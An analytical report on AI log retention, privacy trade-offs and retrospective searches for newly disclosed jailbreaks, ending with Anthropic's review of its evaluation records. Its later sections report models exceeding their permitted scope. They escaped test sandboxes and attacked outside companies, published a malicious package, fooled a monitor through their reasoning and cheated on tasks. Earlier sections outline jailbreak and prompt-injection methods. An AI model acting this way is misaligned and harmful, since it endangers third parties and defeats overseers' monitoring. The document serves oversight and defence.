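The conventions are also unfinished. A notice on OpenTelemetry's old page, *Moved*, directs readers to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry published the conventions with "Development" status and planned to mark them as stable later. Existing software is instructed to keep using its older version of the conventions unless the developer chooses otherwise. A company with several AI products may therefore have the same information under different field names, and a search written for one product can miss records from another.

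### What ISO/IEC 24970 leaves to the operator

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for all AI systems. It requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk. They must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, along with any privacy constraints. They must also cover retention and what happens when the log runs out of space. Possible triggers for an entry include a user's request, its outcome, a potential attack and human oversight.

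According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and this can change later. A newly disclosed bypass is an extreme example. If a company didn't consider hidden text on web pages when it assessed its risks, the assessment gave it no particular reason to save the pages its agents read. A careful company could treat unknown attacks as a risk in themselves and log broadly, but another could use the same process to justify keeping much less. Both would have to document their reasons, so an investigator could at least find out which records the system was never meant to make.

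Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 but was not yet final. The German standards body, DIN, also lists the 2026 text as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

A European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this work to the EU AI Act. In June it was at the earlier enquiry stage. VDE, a German engineering association, says the standard's logging requirements cover how to choose events, how to support monitoring by providers and deployers, and what to put in the instructions for use. The standard refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further guidance. Smith explains that the European standards include an annex that maps them to the law, and that a company that follows them is presumed to comply with it.

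### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act is legally binding, but its logging rules apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, or to monitoring by the provider after sale or by the deployer during use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

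Six months would have been long enough for the company with the poisoned page. But the six-month minimum covers only what the system logs, and Article 12 of the Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage. Those systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems might therefore comply with event logs that contain no full transcripts. An ordinary office assistant probably isn't a high-risk system.

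These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028 and says the delay leaves time to publish the standards. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the postponement. Until those dates, the Act's logging articles don't require any operator to have the records an investigator might look for.

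The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| Record | OpenTelemetry | ISO/IEC draft | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session and time | Start and end times; conversation identifier when available | Timestamps recommended | Start and end of use, for remote biometric identification only |
| Text sent to the model | Opt-in | Inputs relevant to detecting an event | Input that led to a match, for remote biometric identification only |
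| Model version | Answering model recommended | Left to risk assessment | Not specified |
| Sampling settings | Seed if the request includes one; temperature recommended | Left to risk assessment | Not specified |
| Outputs | Opt-in | Outputs relevant to detecting an event | Not specified |
| Chain of thought | No separate field | Left to risk assessment | Not specified |
| Classifier scores | Standard format for evaluation results | Detected attacks can trigger an entry | Not specified |
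| Tool calls | Name recommended; arguments and results opt-in | Left to risk assessment | Not specified |
| Retrieved documents | Opt-in | Left to risk assessment | Reference database, for remote biometric identification only |
| Network logs | Server address recommended | Left to risk assessment | Not specified |

### The records no standard guarantees

An operator of an ordinary agent could follow all three and still lack most of what the company needed. None of them guarantees that investigators will have the exact text sent to the model, the chain of thought, the arguments and results of tool calls, the text of retrieved documents, the agent's memory at the time, or network logs they can link to a session. Nor do they guarantee records of the classifier's version, its threshold, and the scores that fell below it, which would show why a bypass got through.

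Some of these would take very little storage. Version numbers, classifier scores, thresholds and a few hashes might take up 200 bytes per request to the model. For the hypothetical operator with 2 million sessions a day, that would be 8 gigabytes a day if each session involves 20 requests. Storing the full text sent to the model would take 3.2 terabytes a day if each request contains 20,000 tokens at about four bytes each. Much of that text repeats from one request to the next, so storing only the changes would take far less.

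An operator that already keeps full transcripts could save space by storing a hash of the exact text sent with each request, along with the scaffolding's version. An investigator could then rebuild the text from the transcript, hash it and compare the two hashes. A match would show that the model received exactly that text, but a mismatch would be much less informative because a single extra space changes the hash. The method therefore works only if the operator has kept everything needed to rebuild the text exactly.

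## How long records are kept and who may read them

Investigators can search even a complete log only until the operator deletes it. If the operator keeps each record for R days, a search on day T covers only days T − R to T. If a bypass has worked since day 0, that search covers R/T of the period, or all of it if R is at least T. The hypothetical operator with the 30-day window learned of a bypass on day 120, so it can search 30 of the 120 days, or 25%.

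That figure assumes the operator stops deleting at once. If stopping takes a week, only 23 of the original 120 days remain, or 19%. The figure also counts days, and misuse may not be spread evenly over them. Most of the evidence is gone if attackers tried the bypass early and moved on, but most of it may survive if the bypass spread slowly by word of mouth.

A short retention window is better at identifying regular users of a bypass than at showing everything they did. Someone who used it on one random day has a 25% chance of having left a surviving record, while someone who used it on five independently chosen random days has a 76% chance of having left at least one (1 − 0.75⁵). With a surviving record, the operator would know which account to investigate but would still have no records from the first 90 days.

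In July 2026, retrospective reviews turned up an AI incident from April, and in August they turned up one from January. The months alone are enough to tell which windows would have preserved the records:

| Retention window | April incident, found in July (62 to 121 days later) | January incident, found in August (182 to 242 days later) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Lost | Lost |
| Six months | Preserved | Lost |
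| One year | Preserved | Preserved |

An operator that kept logs only for the EU AI Act's six-month minimum would have missed a January incident, because even logs from 31 January would have been gone by August.

Keeping records for 30 days can be enough when a bypass is disclosed quickly. In the Fable 5 case, the US government had heard of the technique within three days of the model's release. Under a 30-day rule, the records from 9 June would have lasted until 9 July, so Anthropic would have had almost four weeks to search or preserve them.

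### Why operators delete records

A company's prompts may include unreleased source code, patient notes or the terms of a merger. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Legal privilege lets clients withhold their exchanges with their lawyers from the other side in a lawsuit. It depends on confidentiality, so a law firm has to consider whether the other side could challenge the privilege if a reviewer at an AI company read such an exchange.

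Where the text contains personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits what an organisation may keep. Under the principle of data minimisation, the organisation may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under the principle of storage limitation, it may keep that data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. The regulation sets no general time limit, so the organisation has to justify the period it chooses.

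Retrospective search is an awkward reason for keeping records, because the operator keeps the text in case someone later discovers a new bypass, and that reasoning could support keeping everything forever. An operator has a better argument if it can base the retention period on evidence, such as how long past incidents took to come to light. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period without arguing for 30 days in particular.

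Stored text is also a target for theft. If the hypothetical operator kept records for a year instead of 30 days, an intruder could steal 730 million sessions instead of 60 million. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that a court can demand any data stored on a server, as OpenAI had learned the year before.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those of chats that users had deleted. The news organisations suing OpenAI suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get round paywalls were more likely to delete their chats.

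The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who used OpenAI's programming interface without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. According to DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data. The order could not restore anything OpenAI had already deleted, and an operator that suspends deletion only after learning of a bypass likewise cannot recover records that are already gone.

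OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

By then the two sides were also arguing over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, because it estimated that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Judge Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

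A search for past uses of a bypass raises the same difficulty. The lawsuit also gives customers a reason to doubt a provider's promise to use stored text only for safety, because a court can order another use even if the provider is sincere.

### The 2026 dispute over zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request. Classifiers still screen the request as it passes through, but the provider can't compare it with earlier requests or review it later. OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible business customers. For other API users, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data*.

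On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered either model. The change affected businesses that had ZDR, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now extends the rule to four later models, starting 9 November for the newest.

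Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across several requests. It gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of a request until the model answers one. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later Anthropic report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

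These examples are good evidence for storing text long enough to connect related requests, but weaker evidence that 30 days is enough for retrospective searches, since operators can learn of a bypass months after someone first uses it.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) describes objections from customers of Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS offers models from several companies. Those customers had been able to tell their lawyers that prompts never left AWS. To use Fable 5, they had to agree to send prompts and outputs to Anthropic, whose staff might review them. This made Anthropic a sub-processor, another company handling the customer's data, so customers had to amend contracts and reconsider the legal basis for each use.

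Healthcare organisations had an additional problem because they might have an agreement to share patients' data with AWS but not with Anthropic. The security researcher Chris Farris worried that US authorities could demand European companies' data. He also criticised AWS for giving security teams no warning before the models and the data-sharing setting went live. Outside Bedrock, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private test questions, DeepLearning.AI reports.

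AWS has since stopped sharing the text with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS therefore stores far fewer innocent conversations, but it also discards the sessions in which a bypass fooled the classifier.

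In August, Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI's answer came about a week later, on 19 August, when *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reaffirmed zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios covered both in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

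Private Safety Processing uses automated systems to read related requests together. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The text either stays on infrastructure that the customer controls or is stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a possible threat, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity.

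OpenAI was already testing the system with early customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that these included Microsoft and Databricks. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets customers keep the text in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the text and send any alerts to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read it. The rollout began on 23 November, Europa Press reported in *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), citing Bloomberg. EFS is now in public beta on Anthropic's platform, AWS and Google Cloud,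 and is due to follow on Microsoft's cloud.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models. On Bedrock, this arrangement lasts until 31 December 2026. If someone discloses a bypass in December that has worked since September, the provider will have no text from any of these customers from before that customer gave up ZDR. For that period, it can only ask the customer what they kept.

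### Who could run a new search

The arrangements differ in who could go back over old text after a disclosure:

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | Who sees the alert | Can the provider search old text for a new bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR | The customer, if anyone | The customer | The provider, as it processes the request | No |
| 30-day rule, direct from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own | Anthropic | Yes, for 30 days |
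| 30-day rule, through Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS can, for up to 30 days; Anthropic lacks the text |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer | The customer; OpenAI sees category and severity | Not stated |
| EFS | The customer | The customer | The customer | Not stated |

OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's announcement describe the detection of threats in current traffic. Neither explains what the company does when it learns of a new bypass and wants to check text its systems have already scanned.

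A new search looks technically possible because, as DeepLearning.AI points out, the provider's software has to unlock and read the text to scan it, even if no employee can. Anthropic describes EFS as analysing "a rolling window of traffic". If the software rereads the whole window on each pass, an updated detector would automatically check all the text in it. If the software reads each conversation once and keeps only a running summary, Anthropic would need to run a separate search, and the customer would have to leave Anthropic's access in place for that.

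Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify the retention period. Europa Press reports that customers must keep prompts and responses for 30 days, whereas The Stack, a technology news site, reports that they store the data under their own retention policies. If customers may keep the text for longer than 30 days, a bank could store it for a year and have records old enough to investigate an incident like the one from January. But the bank's copy helps Anthropic only if Anthropic's software can read records that old.

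Pogorelec reports that the cloud provider operates the safeguards on Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, so Anthropic might also have to give the new detector to AWS or Google and rely on them to run it. Anthropic could instead send the detector to customers to search their own text, but a precise detector can reveal how the bypass works.

Even a successful search might leave the provider knowing very little. EFS reports a possible threat in a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's own staff would have to open the conversations and decide which alerts were real. Unless customers shared what they found, Anthropic couldn't say how many customers the bypass had affected or how often its detector was wrong. OpenAI could count alerts by category, but a category such as cyber misuse would also include alerts unrelated to the new bypass.

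Customers can choose to share relevant text with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a decision or support an abuse investigation. A customer whose account was hijacked has good reason to do so, but a customer may not if its own employee used the bypass.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research argues that ZDR moves the forensic burden to the customer without removing it. Gogia also notes that OpenAI never presented Private Safety Processing as a forensic record. Gogia's argument seems right, so a company that chooses one of these designs needs its own investigators and retention policy. A small software company may have neither, although a large bank probably has both.

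Stronger privacy technology could make a new search harder to arrange. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses confidential computing, which processes data in a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read. Remote attestation lets a customer verify which program is running there before releasing any keys. If customers approve one exact version of the scanning software, each of them may have to approve an update that looks for a new bypass. The talk lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the challenges for such systems.

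### Keeping less than the full text

An operator that can't justify storing whole conversations can store something less revealing, such as classifier scores. Scores take little space, and investigators can use them to find sessions that nearly triggered an alert. But without the text, the operator can't run a new classifier on the conversations or tell whether the model refused or complied. And if the bypass caused the old classifier to score a harmful request as completely harmless, the stored score won't help investigators find it.

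Anthropic keeps content flagged for policy violations for up to two years and the classifier scores derived from that content for up to seven, according to Axoflow, a software vendor. These longer periods do little to help a search for a new bypass, because the sessions most likely to contain it are the ones no classifier flagged, and Anthropic deletes their text after 30 days.

An operator could also store an embedding of each session, which is a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It could then search for sessions whose embeddings are close to that of a disclosed jailbreak. This might find translations and rewordings that a search for exact words would miss. But an embedding tends to reflect the subject of a text, and attackers can use the same jailbreak to ask about many subjects. One hostile sentence on a web page would also barely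 affect the embedding of a long agent session.

Each match would be only a lead, because the investigator couldn't read the conversation to confirm it. Embeddings also protect privacy less than they seem to, since researchers have reconstructed short texts from them.

Aggregate summaries, such as weekly counts of conversations on each topic, reveal much less about individuals. They might show that requests about a certain kind of software flaw doubled in March, which would suggest examining that month more closely. But an operator that has kept only these summaries can't trace the increase to an account, confirm that anyone used the bypass or notify a victim.

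Redaction keeps the conversation but removes personal details. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks such details in text, and anyone can download it. However, investigators often need the names, addresses and account details that redaction removes. In the case of the supplier's poisoned web page, redaction could mask the outside email address to which the agent sent the contract, so investigators would see that it was sent but not to whom.

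The operator could reduce this problem by replacing each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address would always produce the same code, so investigators who learned the attacker's address from a disclosure could compute its code and search the log for it. They couldn't discover an unknown address from the log alone. Under the GDPR, the coded text would still be personal data in the operator's hands, because the operator could link it back to people.

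Operators can restrict and log access to records without altering the text. Under Anthropic's June rules, only a small set of approved reviewers could read a retained conversation, and only if someone had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Their tools prevented copying and exporting, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* still requires the log and approved reviewers, but it gives a flag only as an example of a reason to read a conversation, so other reasons may also qualify.

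That change in wording could matter a great deal after a disclosure. Under the June rules, reviewers could not have opened a random sample of unflagged conversations to see what the classifiers had missed. A new detector would have had to flag those conversations first, and its builders would have had few real examples to test it on.

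## Searching old records for a newly disclosed bypass

An operator that has kept the text of past sessions and is allowed to read it still has to decide what to search for. A disclosure usually describes a technique and gives an example or two, but people who used the technique earlier may have worded it differently. The search team has to work out what every use of the technique would have in common, then write a test for it that software can run on millions of sessions.

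### Turning a disclosure into a query

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) separates a jailbreak into the exploit, which is the wording that gets past the safeguards, and the payload, which is the harmful request that comes with it. A query should target the exploit, because someone who used it months earlier may have asked for something quite different.

The easiest search is for exact strings from the disclosure. An engineer can write one in minutes, and it needs little more than an index of the stored text. It suits jailbreaks that people share, since many users paste them unchanged. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, collected universal jailbreaks and let users vote for the ones that worked, which moved the popular ones to the top of the page. The search misses reworded versions. It also returns records of people who pasted the jailbreak in to ask what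 it does, and there will be more of these once the jailbreak is public. A match from before the disclosure is therefore stronger evidence that someone tried to use the jailbreak than a match from the week after.

Searching for exact strings works best when an agent has acted on outside systems. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package had a fixed name, so anyone with installation logs could search for it. Anthropic gave PyPI's team the indicators.

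A similarity search can find reworded versions of the exploit. The embedding of a whole session mostly reflects its subject, so the team would do better to cut each session into short passages and compare each one with the exploit alone. That requires a lot of storage. If the hypothetical operator's sessions average 20,000 tokens and it cuts them into passages of 500, its 60 million sessions yield 2.4 billion passages. At 4 kilobytes per embedding, the index takes up 9.6 terabytes. The search only ranks passages by similarity, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. It will miss an attack spread over several messages if no single passage resembles the exploit.

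The team can instead train a classifier for the bypass. They reproduce the technique, have a language model write thousands of variants with different wording and payloads, and add similar-looking ordinary requests so that the classifier learns the difference. This takes more work than a string search, but the finished classifier can be small enough to run on every stored session. Its main weakness is that it learns from the variants the team thought of. Testing it on more variants from the same generator will overstate how well it works. A fairer test uses a whole family of variants held back from training, such as every translation.

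### How quickly a trained detector goes out of date

Piet and colleagues measured how well jailbreak detection holds up over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks came from two public collections, and the harmless prompts came from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They trained one detector on the first month of data and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

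Each week, Piet and colleagues had another detector label the new prompts, added those labels to its training set as though they were all correct, and retrained it. Over the ten months of data, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although people had labelled only the first month. It did as well as a detector retrained each week with human labels for all the earlier data.

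Self-training works only while jailbreaks change gradually. If a completely new kind appears, the detector may label it harmless and then train on that mistake. Piet and colleagues built active monitoring for such cases. It takes a prompt that got a harmful answer, separates the exploit from the payload (the harmful question), and attaches the exploit to several other harmful questions. If the model answers those too, the exploit is probably a working jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector. But it needed no labelled examples, and it found some machine-generated attacks that the self-trained detector missed. It could suit old logs well, because the stored replies already show which prompts got a harmful answer.

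These results would look much worse in a real search. About one in six prompts in the dataset is a jailbreak. If 300 of the hypothetical operator's 60 million sessions used the bypass, the rate would be only one in 200,000, and a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would also flag about 60,000 innocent sessions. The study also covers only single messages written by people who weren't trying to evade the detector. Someone who found a bypass and kept it private might be much harder to catch.

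A retrospective search also reverses the order of the experiment by Piet and colleagues, who tested detectors on attacks newer than the training data. An operator trains a detector on the disclosed version of the bypass and uses it to find the cruder attempts that came before. The experiment's figures don't measure how well a detector does this.

Operators have more ways to search old records than they did in 2023. They can use classifiers that read prompt and reply together, or they can give the records to a general-purpose language model with written instructions, which lets them start without a labelled training set.

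### Using a language model as the reader

A language model can follow a conversation over many messages and judge it as a whole. The team describes the bypass in a prompt, asks the model whether a session contains it, and can revise the description the same afternoon. But the model has to read all the records, which for the hypothetical operator means 1.2 trillion tokens, or $1.2 million at $1 per million tokens.

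The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a search of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious chats and had to search the raw transcripts.

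It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

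Using account records to identify who had written the messages cut the list by 95% before anyone opened a transcript. However, an attacker could be in one of the groups set aside. Anthropic thought that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of its vendors in a red-teaming role. The 30 random transcripts were a check on that possibility, but they covered only 8% of the flagged red-teaming sessions.

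The reasoning recorded in a transcript can also mislead a model that reviews it. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 check about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research, and the model found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that this review had caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to mention cheating in their reasoning. But in the Mythos 5 incident, the model's talk of a simulation misled Anthropic's offline monitor. Anthropic found that the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

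Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. The tool calls and results alone did not trigger it. A careful team would have the reader go through each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and accept the extra cost and false alarms.

A reader that stops partway through a long transcript can also miss the attack that matters. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely from the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the model took about 1,800 actions against its permitted target without success. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name and attacked that instead. The first 85% of the transcript looked like an ordinary exercise.

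### Looking for patterns across accounts

Some uses of a bypass are easier to see in account records than in any one conversation. An account might send hundreds of near-identical requests, almost all of which the model refuses. Or the same odd wording might appear in unrelated accounts with different payloads, which suggests that people are sharing an exploit. These searches take fairly little computation because they need only counts, hashes and account details. They miss anyone who used the bypass once or opened a new account each time. They can also flag innocent groups, such as students who all pasted in the same exercise.

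Operators may already have some accounts to start from. Anthropic (2026) uses internal labels called Generative Threat Groups to track actors it has seen abusing AI, and its September threat report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. After a disclosure, it would make sense to check such a group's remaining session records early, even if the wider search doesn't flag them.

### What a two-stage search would find

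None of these methods is both practical to run on every record and accurate enough to rely on alone. A team can combine them in a cascade, in which a lightweight filter checks every record and passes the suspicious ones to a more resource-intensive method.

Suppose that 300 of the hypothetical operator's 60 million stored sessions exploited the bypass. The filter flags 2% of all sessions and catches 90% of the true cases (its recall). A language model then reads the flagged sessions. It recognises 90% of the true cases among them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions it reads (its false-positive rate).

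| | Sessions | Truly exploited | Innocent | Share truly exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In storage | 60,000,000 | 300 | 59,999,700 | 0.0005% |
| After the filter | 1,200,000 | 270 | 1,199,730 | 0.02% |
| After the reader | about 1,443 | 243 | about 1,200 | 17% |

The last figure is the search's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, because the filter missed 30 true cases and the reader missed another 27. At ten minutes each, checking the 1,443 sessions would take one person about six weeks.

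The filter cuts the cost of running the reader from $1.2 million to $24,000, and it leaves far fewer innocent sessions on the list for staff to check. If the reader had gone through all 60 million sessions with the same error rates, it would have flagged 270 true cases and about 60,000 innocent sessions. Staff would then have had to open about 220 sessions for each true case, instead of six.

The weakest assumption is probably the reader's 0.1% false-positive rate. The reader only sees sessions that the filter has already flagged, which should be harder to judge than ordinary traffic. At a rate of 1%, the final list would contain 12,000 innocent sessions and precision would fall to 2%. Long sessions can also raise the rate. If the reader takes each session in 20 pieces and wrongly flags 0.1% of the pieces, it will wrongly flag about 2% of the sessions (1 − 0.999²⁰), or 24,000.

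The team could loosen the filter to miss fewer cases. If flagging 10% of sessions raised the filter's recall to 99%, the search would return 267 true cases and about 6,000 innocent ones. Finding the extra 24 true cases would take five times as much computing, and staff would have to read 4,800 more innocent conversations. That might be worthwhile if each case could mean a stolen database, but it would be hard to justify if the bypass only made the model swear.

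Recall is often higher for accounts than for sessions. If someone used the bypass in five sessions and the search had an independent 19% chance of missing each one, it would miss all five about once in 4,000 times. After finding one, the team could read the account's other sessions and recover some that the cascade had missed. In practice the misses won't be independent, because a person who has found an unusual wording that works will probably keep using it.

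The human reviewers at the end of the cascade also make mistakes. At 17% precision, they'll dismiss about five sessions for every one they confirm, and they could easily dismiss a true case along with the false ones. In a related setting, Anthropic found that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives when its monitors flagged flawed training environments. If reviewers dismissed a tenth of the true cases, the operator would confirm about 219 of the original 300, or 73%.

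### Anthropic's searches of its own test records

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, but Anthropic searched for any sign that Claude had reached the internet, by any route, from an environment that should have been sealed. A search for the technique OpenAI's models used would have missed all of Anthropic's incidents, because Claude got online through a misconfiguration that had left environments built by the evaluation company Irregular connected to the internet.

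Anthropic's ordinary misuse detectors would have been little help. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. When Anthropic later ran its cyber classifiers on the incident transcripts, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the prompt described an attack. They also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They would presumably have flagged most of the harmless runs too, and Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations because they flag so much.

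The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got internet access. On 23 July, staff found transcripts that suggested Claude had got access, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. In four of them, Claude attacked the same company. In one of the other two, 15 outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package.

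The first scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling transcripts for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned them and found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

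Anthropic attributes the gap to an "agentic search", which it chose because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In an agentic search, a model typically selects what to look at next instead of applying one fixed test to every record. This can be fast, but the model may never open some batch of records, and the results may not show that it skipped them. Anthropic doesn't explain how the search missed this set.

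Anthropic's account suggests that the search missed the incident mainly because it didn't cover the right transcripts, since the incident came to light once Anthropic scanned them. A more accurate classifier would not have helped if nobody ran it on those files. Anthropic noticed the gap only when it had to gather the material for somebody else. A full list of evaluation runs, checked against a separate source such as the records of which computing jobs had run, might have exposed it in July.

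Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, subagent logs, training environments, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) flagged by that pass. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

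That wording does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic had already found some in a separate check of recent internal evaluations. Models had made use of several misconfigurations, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. The wider search could also have missed some sessions. An agent can run a script that contacts a server without the server's address appearing in the transcript, and a filter that looks only for addresses would not flag that session.

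Other organisations also searched their records. By 31 August, METR (2026) had completed an initial scan of its evaluations and had no evidence that agents hacked third parties during them. It promised a more detailed update.

### The complaint from Congress

Anthropic found these incidents because another company had disclosed one. Representative Greg Casar of Texas made this a central criticism. According to Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), he and dozens of other members of Congress asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information on 10 August. Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar judged the reply insufficient.

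In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident then public had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had not started looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In the letter, Casar also asked which dates, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. These are the right questions to ask about any search, because a count of records means little without a description of what was left out. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the network logs. OpenAI had admitted that in late May one of its teams saw its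 models communicating without permission but did not escalate the matter.

On 31 August, two days before the letter, Anthropic conceded much of the main criticism, saying that its work on monitoring agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had since extended offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. In July it had also admitted that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

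On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the January incident, which showed that there had been more than three. It also reported that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests on the incident transcripts. The monitors address future incidents, but Casar was right about the past ones. The January incident makes the delay look worse, because Anthropic took at least six months to find it.

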